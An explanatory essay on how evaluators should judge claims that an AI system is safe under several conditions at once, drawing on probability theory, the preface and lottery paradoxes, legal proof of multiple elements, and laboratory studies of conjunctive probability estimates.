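# How evaluators judge claims that a system is safe under several conditions at once

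## What a compound safety claim says and how probable it can be

A compound safety claim is a claim that a system is safe under each of several stated conditions. A carmaker makes one by promising that its brakes work in rain, on ice and with a full load. A software company makes one, often without noticing, by releasing an AI assistant to everybody at once. The evaluator who judges the claim may be an engineer, a regulator, an outside tester or another AI model. Judging it is harder than it looks, because a claim with many parts can be doubtful even when each part has good support.

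There seem to be no experiments in which evaluators judge compound claims about AI systems, so the evidence comes from probability theory, laboratory tasks, physicians, engineering and the practice of arguing for a system's safety. Probability theory applies fully to AI because its rules hold for every subject. They require the probabilities in a judgement to be consistent with one another, but don't determine which probabilities to assign.

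Suppose a developer claims that its assistant is safe in English and in Portuguese, with and without tools (such as web search or code execution), and for adult and child users. "Safe" here means fewer than one harmful answer in ten thousand conversations, so the claim is either true or false for each kind of conversation. The developer has listed six conditions, but every conversation has a language, a tool setting and a type of user, which makes eight kinds of conversation. A listener can interpret the claim in at least three ways.

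### Alone, together, or most of the time

On the one-at-a-time reading, the assistant is safe under each condition taken alone. A tester starts with an adult who writes in English without tools, then changes one condition at a time from this starting point by switching the language to Portuguese, turning the tools on, or replacing the adult with a child. Even if the assistant passes every time, the tester has covered only four of the eight kinds of conversation and has not tested a Portuguese-speaking child with tools.

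On the together reading, the assistant is safe in all eight. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, make the corresponding point about hazards in engineering. An argument over two hazards needs a part for each hazard, a third for the case in which both occur together, and perhaps more for a hazard that recurs before the system has recovered.

The share-of-uses reading is weaker. It means that the assistant is safe in a stated proportion of its conversations. This proportion is a weighted average, so it can be high even if the assistant fails a small group of users. If children account for 2% of conversations, an assistant that fails every child can still be safe in 98% of its uses.

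Assessors also use averages to combine their confidence in the parts of an argument, and these averages need more care. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, 60% of the risk lies with one hazard alone, 30% with another alone and 10% with everything else. An assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident about these parts, so the weighted average is 90.5%. That figure is right if exactly one of the three cases will turn out to matter. But a released assistant meets all its cases repeatedly, and if the probability that it is safe in one of them is 80%, the probability that it is safe in all of them cannot be higher than 80%. The discussion below concerns this more demanding claim, that a system is safe in all its cases together.

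### What the probability is a probability of

Safety engineers put such claims at the top of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) quotes the definition in the standard ISO/IEC 15026, which also calls for explicit assumptions and an argument that others can audit. Reviewers challenge the argument with defeaters, which are specific doubts that would weaken or overturn one of its steps.

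A safety claim can include a probability, such as a limit of one harmful answer in ten thousand. An evaluator's confidence that the assistant stays under that limit is a separate quantity. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts a sunny day. If such predictions have come true 19 times in 20, and the record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can be 95% confident in this one. The 95% measures how reliable the forecasts are and is not part of the prediction itself. A developer can raise confidence in a claim by allowing a higher probability of harm within it. Evaluators may be less confident that a system poses no risk at all than that serious harm has at most some small, stated probability.

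A component probability is the probability that the system is safe under one of the conditions, and the joint probability is the probability that it is safe under all of them. Both measure confidence that the system meets the standard, not how often it fails. For example, an evaluator who assigns a component probability of 0.95 to Portuguese thinks the assistant very likely meets the standard above in that language. This does not mean that the assistant gives harmful answers in 5% of Portuguese conversations, which would certainly break the standard.

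### From the parts to the whole

The first constraint is the conjunction rule, under which a joint probability cannot exceed any of its component probabilities. Every possibility in which the assistant is safe in both languages is also one in which it is safe in English, and there may be others in which it is safe only in English. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that the rule holds whether or not the two events are related. It also holds in several nonstandard theories of uncertain belief, so an evaluator cannot avoid it by rejecting standard probability theory.

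To get from a ceiling to an actual figure, one multiplies conditional probabilities in a chain:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The evaluator estimates the probability that the system is safe under A, then the probability that it is safe under B if it is safe under A, and so on. The order doesn't change the answer, though some orders are easier to think about. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the probabilities of safety under A, B and C are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 when taken separately. They suppose that the probability for B rises to 0.89 if the system is safe under A, and that the probability for C rises to 0.95 if it is safe under both A and B. The joint probability is then 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95, or about 0.761.

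Many people remember a shorter rule, which is to multiply the component probabilities. It is correct when the conditions are independent, meaning that safety under some of them doesn't change the probability of safety under the others. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) gives an example with two boxes of marbles. In one box, half the marbles are black, and in the other, 80% are. Someone who draws one marble from each box gets two black ones with probability 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, because the draws are independent.

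Two conditions are dependent when safety under one changes the probability of safety under the other. In the example with components of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the plain product is 0.612, while the chain gave 0.761. The components are the same in both calculations, so they do not determine the probability of the compound claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) states more formally that the probability of a conjunction is not a function of the probabilities of its parts.

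### Bounds for an evaluator who knows nothing about dependence

The component probabilities limit the joint probability to a range. By the conjunction rule, the joint probability can be no higher than the smallest component probability. The lower bound depends on the doubt about each condition, which is one minus its component probability. If the compound claim is false, at least one condition has failed, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the doubts. The joint probability is therefore at least one minus the sum of the doubts, or at least zero if the doubts add up to more than one. Engineers who apply this lower bound to safety cases call it the sum-of-doubts method.

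The same result appears in logic as a theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some assignment of probabilities reaches this limit exactly. So nobody can raise the lower bound on a compound claim's probability without knowing something about how its conditions depend on each other.

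An assistant might have a 0.95 probability of being safe under each of five conditions. The evaluator's uncertainty can then be represented as 100 equally likely outcomes, with the assistant unsafe under any given condition in five of them. If those five are different for each condition, the assistant is unsafe under at least one condition in 25 outcomes, and the joint probability of safety is 0.75. If they are the same five for every condition, the joint probability is 0.95. If the conditions are independent, the unsafe outcomes overlap a little, and the joint probability is 0.95^5, or about 0.774.

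The doubts add up exactly when no two failures can occur together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly give the condition as independence, under which the total doubt in the example is 0.226, not 0.25.

For five conditions at 0.95, the joint probability under independence is only 0.024 above the lower bound and 0.176 below the upper bound. An evaluator who multiplies high component probabilities therefore already gets close to the lowest joint probability they allow. The range widens as conditions are added. With twenty conditions at 0.95, the lower bound is zero, the product is 0.358 and the upper bound is still 0.95. To guarantee a joint probability of at least 0.95 for five equally probable conditions, whatever their dependence, an evaluator needs 0.99 for each. Assuming independence lowers that requirement only to 0.9898, which hardly justifies the assumption.

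Adding conditions to a claim differs from adding evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine an engineer who wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code, and who is 95% confident of this from testing and 90% confident from an automatic analysis of the code. If the two methods go wrong independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. Both methods support the same claim. But a compound claim that a system is safe in two languages is false if the system is unsafe in either one, so an evaluator who applies the engineer's calculation to it will greatly overestimate its probability.

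### Why an answer above the product can be correct

The conditions in a safety claim about an AI system are rarely independent. The same model answers in both languages, and the same safety training shaped its behaviour towards adults and children. Barrett and colleagues describe this problem in a plan to detect new kinds of cyberattack, revise the safety case and take the system offline in time. These tasks may share a budget, a team and a body of research, so whatever helps or harms one is likely to affect the others in the same way.

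An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an evaluator thinks it 90% probable that the safety training worked in a general way. If it did, the assistant has a 0.99 probability of being safe under each of five conditions. If it did not, that probability is 0.59. Suppose also that, given whether the training worked, the outcomes under the five conditions are independent. Each component probability is then 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.59 = 0.95, as before. The joint probability is 0.90 × 0.99⁵ + 0.10 × 0.59⁵, which is 0.863.

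The probability that the assistant is safe under all five conditions is the product of a chain of conditional probabilities. Safety under the first condition has probability 0.95. Learning that the assistant is safe there makes it more likely that the training worked, which raises the probability for the second condition to 0.965. The third, fourth and fifth factors, each conditional on safety under all the earlier conditions, are 0.975, 0.981 and 0.984. The product is about 0.86, so an evaluator who gives that answer is correct. A critic who insists on 0.774 has multiplied 0.95 by itself five times, which wrongly treats the conditions as independent.

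| Five conditions, each with component probability 0.95 | All safe | At least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| No two failures can occur together | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Failures are independent | 0.774 | 0.226 |
| Safety has a shared cause, as in the invented case | 0.863 | 0.137 |
| Failures always occur together | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Dependence can also lower the joint probability below the product. For example, a developer with a fixed budget may make the assistant safer in English at the expense of Portuguese. The table shows that the joint probability cannot fall far below the product when the component probabilities are high. Still, an evaluator who puts the joint probability above the product because of a shared cause should be able to name that cause. Otherwise, they could justify any number up to the smallest component probability by saying that the conditions are related.

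The right-hand column of the table gives the probability that the claim is false, meaning that the assistant is unsafe under at least one of the five conditions. This probability and the probability that it is safe under all five must add up to one. "Unsafe under all five" is a much stronger statement, with a probability of 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million, if failures are independent. An evaluator who finds it absurd that the assistant would fail under every condition has learned almost nothing about whether it fails under at least one. Because the claim covers all five conditions, one established breach of the standard refutes it, while a pass under one condition still leaves the other four to be shown.

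### Two ways for a judgement to be wrong

Psychologists judge probability estimates by their coherence, meaning whether a person's estimates are consistent with one another under the laws of probability, and by their correspondence, meaning whether they match the facts. Nilsson and colleagues observe that research on joint probabilities has focused almost entirely on coherence, and they worry that this has made people look worse at estimating these probabilities than they are.

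With marbles, a researcher can check both coherence and correspondence because the contents of the boxes are known. No such list exists for a single AI system. Tversky and Kahneman point out that, outside random sampling, probability theory only constrains how probabilities relate to each other and does not supply the correct probability of an event. So a researcher can always check whether an evaluator's probabilities are coherent, but needs outcomes, usually from many claims, to check correspondence.

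The best-known failure of coherence is the conjunction fallacy, in which someone judges a conjunction to be more probable than one of its components. In the Linda problem, most respondents rank "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". If an evaluator gives two conditions probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70, a joint judgement of 0.80 is a single conjunction fallacy because it exceeds one of them, and a joint judgement of 0.97 is a double conjunction fallacy because it exceeds both.

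An evaluator overestimates a joint probability when they judge it to be higher than the correct value, which can happen without a conjunction fallacy. Suppose two independent conditions each have a probability of 0.70, and an evaluator judges their joint probability to be 0.69. This satisfies the conjunction rule because 0.69 does not exceed either component probability. But the correct answer is 0.49, so the estimate is 0.20 too high, an error in the direction that leads to unsafe systems being approved. If the evaluator has no view about dependence, the three probabilities are coherent, since the joint probability could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70. They become incoherent once the evaluator also accepts that the conditions are independent, but a test that counts only conjunction fallacies would miss the error.

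An evaluator can also commit a conjunction fallacy while correctly judging the joint probability, which is the one that matters for approval. Suppose two conditions are so closely linked that their correct joint probability is 0.94, and an evaluator judges the components at 0.93 and 0.96 and the joint probability at 0.94. The joint judgement is correct, but it is a single conjunction fallacy because it exceeds the 0.93 given to one component. Counts of fallacies and measures of overestimation can therefore rank the same evaluators differently, and the counts become less informative as a claim includes more conditions. For five independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.95, a joint judgement of 0.94 is too high by 0.166 but still obeys the conjunction rule.

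## Whether support for each part justifies accepting the whole

Evaluators usually accept or reject a claim rather than report a probability, and other people rely on their decision. If an evaluator has accepted that an assistant is safe in English and that it is safe in Portuguese, it seems obvious that they have accepted that it is safe in both. This step relies on what philosophers call the conjunction principle, by which anyone justified in accepting A and in accepting B is justified in accepting A and B together. It is different from the conjunction rule, which limits how probable a conjunction can be. Mathematicians can use the principle without risk because two proved theorems are as certain together as they are separately. Two puzzles from around 1960 show the risk of using it when the evidence falls short of proof.

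### The author who expects mistakes

Authors often end a preface by taking responsibility for any errors that remain, and some, such as R. L. Wilder in a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, admit that there are errors. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, pointed out that an author who admits this believes every statement in the book but also believes that at least one of them is false. He has good evidence for the second belief, since readers found mistakes in his earlier books. Each belief is reasonable, yet they cannot all be true.

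Makinson used no numbers, but suppose the book makes 300 independent statements, each with a 0.99 probability of being true. The probability that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so the probability of at least one error is about 0.951. An author who accepts anything with a probability of at least 0.95 therefore accepts each of the 300 statements and also accepts that at least one of them is wrong.

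Makinson tentatively answered that a person can be rational in each belief without having a rational set of beliefs. He admitted the unwelcome implication that the author must change his beliefs if he wants the whole set to be rational. It is hard to see which belief the author should change, because if he knew where the mistake was, he would already have corrected it.

A developer can end up in the same position. Suppose its reviewers have approved a new assistant as safe under each of 300 conditions, but each of the developer's last five releases proved unsafe under some condition that a reviewer had approved. The developer has good reason to trust each approval and also to expect that at least one is wrong. If that expectation is correct, the claim that the assistant is safe under all 300 conditions is false.

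### A million tickets

The philosopher Henry Kyburg presented the other puzzle at a meeting in 1959. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, quotes a version that Kyburg published in 1970. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999, and if high probability is ever enough to accept a statement, it is enough to accept this one. The same goes for every other ticket. By the conjunction principle, anyone who accepts all these statements may accept that no ticket will win, although they know that one will.

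The principle that accepting each part justifies accepting the whole fails if a person may accept any claim whose probability meets a fixed threshold below one. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a lottery has a million tickets and one winner. Someone may accept that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose, since the probability of that is 0.999998. They can keep adding tickets until they have 10,000, when the probability that all of them lose is exactly 0.99. Adding ticket 10,001 lowers the probability below the threshold, even though that ticket is no more likely to win than any of the others. Raising the threshold to another value below one doesn't solve the problem, because the same failure occurs in a large enough lottery.

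In *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven calls the threshold view the Lockean thesis. The thesis is that it is rational to believe something outright if and only if it is rational to believe it to a degree above some threshold close to one. This conflicts with the conjunction principle and the principle that forbids believing contradictions, although all three seem innocuous.

The peculiarities of numerical probability can't explain away the lottery paradox, because the preface paradox raises a similar problem without any numbers. Nor can we blame the preface paradox on the vagueness of everyday belief, since the problem also arises in a lottery, where the odds are exact.

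### Giving up the principle, or the threshold

Kyburg rejected the principle and jokingly called the insistence on applying it everywhere "conjunctivitis". On his view, a person can accept each of a million statements without being committed to their conjunction. The drawback is that someone who has accepted two premises separately must check whether they are acceptable together before drawing a conclusion that needs both.

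Logicians have worked out how far the principle holds. Makinson discusses a weakened rule from a system that the logician James Hawthorne proposed in 1996. Under this rule, if one claim reaches the threshold and another is certain given the same evidence, a person may accept both together. Adding a condition that is certain therefore does not reduce the margin above the threshold, but adding any other condition may. Makinson himself proposes keeping conjunction as a "lossy" rule, which people may use as long as they track a calculable bound on the error.

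Others keep the principle and drop the threshold. The strictest version is that nobody should accept anything uncertain, so nobody should accept that ticket 1 will lose until after the draw. Kyburg had replied by 1963 that this demand would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world. It would be just as impractical in safety work, where a finite number of tests can't establish with certainty that a rate of harmful answers is below one in ten thousand.

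Makinson identifies a pragmatic compromise in earlier work on reasoning by computers, including his own. A reasoning system accepts a conclusion once it is probable enough, then treats it as certain unless something forces a retraction. This saves much bookkeeping. A checklist works the same way, since once a reviewer has ticked a box, a condition that barely passed looks the same as one that passed easily. Makinson thinks it foolhardy to discard the degrees of support when they are available.

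Another proposal treats justification as permission. A person may be permitted to believe of each ticket that it will lose without being permitted to hold all of those beliefs at once, just as someone may be able to afford any one dish on a menu but not all of them.

The philosopher Martin Smith ties acceptance to what he calls normic support rather than to probability. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim's falsity would need more explanation than its truth. Suppose a competent team tests an assistant in Portuguese and reports that it meets the standard. If it does not, something has gone wrong that needs explaining, perhaps a faulty test or a biased sample. But if ticket 1 wins the lottery, nobody needs to explain why, since some ticket had to win. So on Smith's view the odds alone do not justify believing that ticket 1 will lose, and the lottery paradox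 does not arise.

Normic support also preserves the conjunction principle. A claim has normic support if it is true in all the most normal situations compatible with the evidence. If A and B are each true in all of those situations, so is their conjunction. This creates a difficulty with long conjunctions. If each of the 300 statements in the book has normic support, then so does the claim that all of them are true, although its probability is only 0.049.

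That may be tolerable in a theory of justified belief, but it is a poor rule for releasing a system. Users face whatever risk the system poses, and explaining a failure afterwards does not reduce that risk. An evaluator can refuse to use the conjunction principle for approvals without settling the philosophical dispute, because none of these theories changes the joint probability.

### The same problem in court

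Courts cannot leave a claim undecided. In most civil cases in the United States, the plaintiff must prove the claim to be more probable than not, which lawyers usually express as a probability above 50%. The law also divides a claim into elements, such as negligence and the harm it caused, and requires the same standard of proof for each. If a plaintiff proves two independent elements to 60% each, both meet the standard, but the probability of the whole claim is 36%, or 21.6% with three such elements. This raises the question of whether a plaintiff who proves every element should win when the whole claim is more likely false than true.

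Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, trace the problem to a 1971 article by Laurence Tribe but credit the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen with starting the debate. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), Cohen denied that the multiplication rule applies to the core of legal proof. He counted the conjunction problem among several paradoxes that arise from treating legal proof as ordinary probability, and he developed an alternative concept of probability. Legal scholars did not generally accept it, though many came to share his doubts about using standard probability in court.

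In *Death of Paradox*, Clermont replaces multiplication with a rule from fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true. Under this rule, a conjunction is as strong as its weakest part, so a claim with one element established to 60% and another to 70% is itself established to 60%. Schwartz and Sober object that one of Clermont's examples works only because he treats an element at 70% as if it were fully established. If the percentages are read as probabilities, the rule always gives the highest probability the conjunction could have, which is correct only when the less probable element cannot be true without the other.

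Schwartz and Sober propose a simpler solution. The paradox depends on two rules, that a plaintiff wins by proving each element and that a plaintiff wins only by proving the whole claim. They drop the first, so proving each element is necessary but not sufficient. If the probability of any element is below 50%, the probability of the whole claim must be too, but if every element passes, the jury still has to consider the claim as a whole. They surveyed standard jury instructions and found that only 11 of 47 jurisdictions in civil cases, and 15 of 45 in criminal cases, told juries to find for the claimant once each element was proved.

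They add that the elements of a real claim are usually dependent. This can make the whole claim more likely than not, but only if the dependence is strong. For example, if the first element has a probability of 60%, the second must have a probability of more than 83% given the first for the whole claim's probability to exceed 50%.

Many scholars resist this solution because it seems unfair to plaintiffs. A plaintiff with four independent elements would need to prove each to about 84%, which seems high under a 50% standard. Schwartz and Sober suspect that people untrained in probability make the math error of averaging the elements' probabilities. In 2017 they knew of no empirical study showing that this error leads juries to wrong verdicts.

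### What mock jurors do

In *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, Irvine (2024) tested how lay people handle the problem. In the first of four studies, 766 online participants read about Bill, who bought a house from Steve and then discovered a plumbing fault. Steve had known about the fault but described the plumbing as "excellent" on a disclosure form. Participants read either strong or weak evidence for Bill's fraud claim and had to consider either two or four elements of the claim.

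On average, participants put the probability that Bill had proven his case at 82% with strong evidence and 53% with weak evidence. The number of elements made almost no difference, with averages of 66% for two elements and 68% for four, and about three quarters of participants found for Bill with either number. Irvine also tested whether the study could have missed a difference and ruled out even the smallest fall that multiplying the elements' probabilities would have produced. Dependence between the elements could justify this result only if the two extra elements were practically certain once the others were true.

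Instructions did not seem to help, though the evidence is thin. In the second study, 93 participants read the weak version with four elements. Some were told to find for Bill if each of the four was more probably true than not. The others were given an instruction that allowed them to find against him even then. Bill won 57% of the verdicts in the first group and 54% in the second. Irvine takes this as a sign that people do not appreciate the difference between the two instructions, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

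In the third study, Irvine gave 251 people the probability of each element in twelve versions of Bill's case, all with two elements. Irvine first explained independence to the participants and told them the elements were independent, so the correct joint probability was the product. Irvine then matched each person to whichever of several possible strategies was closest to their twelve answers, or to none if the answers were more than ten percentage points away on average. More than half (139 people) averaged the two probabilities, and only 21 multiplied them.

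Some of the twelve cases show why averaging is dangerous:

| Probabilities of the two elements | Product | Average | Both elements above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 90% | 36% | 65% | No |
| 60% and 60% | 36% | 60% | Yes |
| 80% and 60% | 48% | 70% | Yes |
| 90% and 70% | 63% | 80% | Yes |

The first two cases are equally probable, but someone who averages prefers the one with a failed element, because the strong element makes up for the weak one. In four of the twelve cases, both elements passed but the product of their probabilities was below 50%. 68% of participants found for Bill in all four of these cases, and only 9% found for him in none. Irvine doesn't call these verdicts wrong, since the instructions were deliberately as ambiguous as real ones. But most of the probability estimates were too high.

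Practising the relevant calculation on a short page about probability, with a quiz, made people somewhat more likely to use it, but most still did not. Of those who saw the page before the cases, 12% multiplied the probabilities, compared with 4% of those who saw it afterwards.

The fourth study most closely resembles a sign-off procedure. Irvine told 399 participants how likely each element was, using phrases such as "somewhat likely", and varied what they did before judging the whole case. One group gave a number for each element, another decided yes or no on each, and a third judged the whole case directly. Of the 124 people who gave numbers, 75 averaged them and 6 multiplied them.

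To compare all three groups, Irvine asked participants at the end what number they attached to each phrase. By this measure, 72% of those who had decided yes or no on each element showed no consistent strategy, compared with 57% of those who had skipped the elements and 42% of those who had given numbers. Deciding yes or no on each element seems to have made judgements of the whole less consistent than not considering the elements separately. However, it did not make people more lenient. When every element passed but the product did not, the three groups were about equally likely to go by the elements every time.

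Irvine found only two older experiments. Goldsmith (1978) asked Norwegian law students about evidence in criminal cases, for example whether a cigarette lighter in a stolen car belonged to the defendant and whether the defendant had left it there. The students generally gave higher estimates for both together than he calculated from their estimates for each part. Wiggins and Breckler (1990) ran a six-hour mock civil trial and compared a single overall verdict with a form that also asked about separate issues. The form led to higher damages but did not change who won.

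### Signing off conditions one at a time

Even if a safety reviewer finds that each condition meets a threshold of support, the compound claim may still fall below it. Checking each condition separately is still useful, because a single condition below the threshold is enough to reject the claim. A reviewer who forms only an overall impression could miss that condition, especially if they average across conditions and the others are strong.

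It is less certain that the experiments apply to safety reviewers. Irvine's participants were lay people recruited online, who worked alone, judged claims with two or four parts and applied a threshold of 50%. Safety reviewers may know the system well and usually demand far more certainty. Averaging overstates the joint probability only slightly for two independent conditions at 0.99 each, giving 0.99 instead of 0.980. With twenty such conditions, the average is still 0.99 but the joint probability is 0.818. If reviewers were as insensitive to the number of conditions as Irvine's participants were to the number of elements, their overestimates would be largest for claims with many conditions. Nobody appears to have tested this with safety reviewers.

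The argument about fairness, however, does not carry over to developers. A high bar for each element may seem unfair to a plaintiff who has suffered a real loss and must prove what happened from imperfect evidence. But a developer that wants to release a system is asking other people to bear the risk, and it can run more tests or make a narrower claim.

Dividing the work among several reviewers creates another problem. *Jury Voting Paradoxes*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, describes how a court can hold a defendant liable when no juror believed the defendant was at fault. This can happen when jurors answer separate questions and a judge combines the answers. Similarly, if three reviewers decide on three conditions by majority vote and each doubts a different condition, every condition passes by two votes to one. The system is approved even though all three reviewers believe the compound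 claim is false.

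## Laboratory tests with known probabilities

Irvine's mock jurors were judging a story, and no one can know the true probability that the house seller in it committed fraud. Psychologists avoid this problem by using marbles, dice and spinners. A researcher who has filled boxes with marbles, for example, can calculate the correct joint probability and measure how far each participant's answer is from it.

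### Betting on seven draws

In a much-cited early experiment, reported in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between betting on a single event and betting on a series of events. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes three of the events. The simple event was drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The conjunctive event was drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag with 90% red marbles. The disjunctive event was drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles.

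The simple event has a probability of 0.50. Getting seven reds in a row, with a 0.9 chance of red on each try, has a probability of 0.9⁷, or 0.478. Getting at least one red in seven tries, with a 0.1 chance on each try, has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁷, or 0.522. Most people preferred to bet on seven reds over the simple event, and on the simple event over at least one red in seven tries, choosing the less likely outcome both times.

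These two mistakes are equivalent, because missing red seven times when 10% of the marbles are red is exactly as probable as drawing red seven times when 90% are. Someone who puts the chance of at least one red below 0.50 must, to be consistent, put the chance of no red above 0.50, although it is 0.478. If a red marble in the second bag stands for a failure, people overestimated the chance of a run without failures. Bar-Hillel concluded that people judge the probability of a compound event to be too close to that of its components, so they overestimate conjunctions and underestimate disjunctions.

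A choice between bets shows the direction of an error but little about its size. Someone who prefers betting on seven reds to betting on an even chance overestimates the probability of seven reds by at least 0.022, perhaps far more. A preference for longer games can't explain the choices, because it would also have led people to favor the disjunctive bet.

People made a related error even with money at stake. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes a bet that Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 undergraduates in 1983. Each student chose one of three color sequences and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The first sequence was red, green, red, red, red, and the second was the same sequence with a green in front. The first appears whenever the second does, yet 65% of the students bet on the second. The first has about a 12.5% chance of appearing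 and the second about 8.1%, so these students reduced their chance of winning by about a third.

### Three spinners

Participants in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) estimated probabilities instead of betting. They saw three spinners, each with a black sector, and judged how likely all three arrows were to stop on black. The correct answer was 0.125, 0.016 or 0.002, depending on the spinners. For example, three half-black spinners give 0.125, and other sets gave the same probability with sectors of unequal size.

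Spinners seemed a fair test because decision analysts use them to help clients express probabilities, and a survey sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency had used a pair of them to show the risk from hazardous waste. Fewer than half of the participants consistently obeyed the conjunction rule by keeping the joint probability at or below that of the least likely spinner. The group as a whole greatly overestimated the joint probability, and even participants who obeyed the rule tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

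Many people misunderstood how the probabilities combine, however Fischhoff put the question. In case they understood the spinners but could not express a number as small as 0.002, he also asked how many of the 12 sets would end with all three arrows on black, which needs only a whole number as an answer. He gave some participants the component probabilities as percentages and asked others to imagine a lottery with a $100 prize.

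In another version, the three spinners stood for a leak from a landfill, exposure to the leaked chemicals and illness from the exposure. Harm required all three, so anyone who overestimated the joint probability was too worried. A compound safety claim requires the system to be safe under every condition, so the same mistake makes an evaluator too trusting. Research on conjunctions therefore doesn't show that people are generally complacent about risk.

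The error does not seem limited to one kind of question. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied whether the events were repeatable or unique, whether one could cause another, and whether people answered in percentages or in chances. People appeared to use different strategies in different situations, but all of the strategies led them to overestimate the probability of the conjunction.

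### Learning the odds from experience

Fischhoff's participants were shown the odds, but evaluators usually have to learn them from tests. Nilsson and colleagues' first experiment required similar learning. The participants were 29 students at the University of Basel, most of whom studied psychology and had taken at least one statistics course. A screen showed five boxes of solid and striped marbles. Two boxes contained 95% solid marbles, and the others contained 80%, 50% and 20%, but the students had to discover these proportions for themselves.

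A student first predicted how many of the next ten marbles from a box would be solid, then watched the computer draw them one at a time. After four rounds per box, the student had seen 40 marbles from each. The researchers made the proportions drawn exactly match those in the boxes, so a student who remembered every draw had all the information needed to answer perfectly.

The students then estimated the probability of drawing a solid or striped marble from a single box, and the probability of two outcomes together, such as a solid marble from the black box and a striped one from the red box. They judged 10 single events and 20 joint ones, each twice. Two students then left, and the rest watched another 40 draws from each box and made all the estimates again.

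The instructions explained that a joint question asks for the single probability of the combined outcome. Students were also more likely to receive a bonus the closer their estimates came to the true probabilities. These precautions make it less likely that students simply misunderstood the questions or didn't care, but the task was tedious and took an hour, and some students gave quite different answers to the same question.

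In the results below, the mean error is the average of each estimate minus the true value, so a positive figure means overestimation on average. The root mean squared error measures the typical size of an error in either direction.

| | After 40 marbles per box | After 80 marbles per box |
|---|---|---|
| Component estimates: correlation with the truth | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Component estimates: mean error | +0.03 | +0.04 |
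| Joint estimates: correlation with the truth | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Joint estimates: root mean squared error | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Joint estimates: mean error | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| Share of joint estimates with a conjunction fallacy | 49% | 50% |

Experience made the students better at telling likely combinations from unlikely ones, but they overestimated the joint probabilities by almost as much as before. Their root mean squared error fell from 0.30 to 0.26, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

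Errors about single boxes account for little of this. If two components of 0.50 are each overestimated by 0.04, their product is about 0.29 instead of 0.25. Most of the remaining error must come from how the students combined the components. For most of those who answered consistently, a weighted average predicted the joint estimates better than multiplication did. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the fallacies either, because students whose answers varied more when they were asked again did not commit more of them. In a second experiment, people overestimated less when they could see their own component estimates while judging the combinations.

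Whether this overestimation matters depends on the decision. Suppose three systems have true joint probabilities of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45, and an evaluator overestimates each by 0.17. The evaluator will still rank them correctly and pick the best one. But if the rule is to approve any system with a joint probability of at least 0.90, the evaluator will wrongly approve the first system, estimating its probability at 0.92. On this evidence, more testing of each condition could improve an evaluator's ranking and still leave the evaluator approving too many systems.

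But the figure of 0.17 shouldn't be applied to safety claims. It is an average over 20 combinations, and only two boxes had a proportion of 0.95, so at most one combination could have paired two components that high. On average over the experiment, the students put the chance of a solid marble from those two boxes at 0.83 and 0.82. Someone who averaged these two figures would put the joint probability at about 0.83, well below the correct 0.90. Underestimating the components can therefore hide, or even outweigh, a mistake in combining them.

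### A button instead of a jar

In all these experiments, the overall error was in the same direction. Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, reversed it by changing the story presented with the numbers.

They first repeated the disjunctive bet with an imaginary jar of 20 marbles, one of them red. A player draws 20 times, putting the marble back each time, and wins by drawing the red one at least once. The probability of winning is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The alternative was a single draw from another jar, with a 60%, 65% or 70% chance of winning. A separate group of 100 people considered each version. At 60%, 74 people preferred the single draw, even though it was the worse bet, compared with 71 at 65% and 72 at 70%.

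Other groups estimated the chance of drawing a red marble at least once from jars of 20, 100 and 300 marbles. Each jar held one red marble, and the number of draws, made with replacement, equaled the number of marbles. The correct answer is 63% or 64% in every case. The average estimates were 42%, 38% and 38%.

Yousif and Keil then replaced the jar with a button that had a 1 in 100 chance of giving a prize each time someone pressed it. Pressing it 100 times gives the same 63% chance of at least one prize as drawing 100 times from the jar of 100 marbles. Of 100 people, 71 preferred the 100 presses to a single press with a 65% chance. About half still preferred them when the single press offered a 70% or 75% chance.

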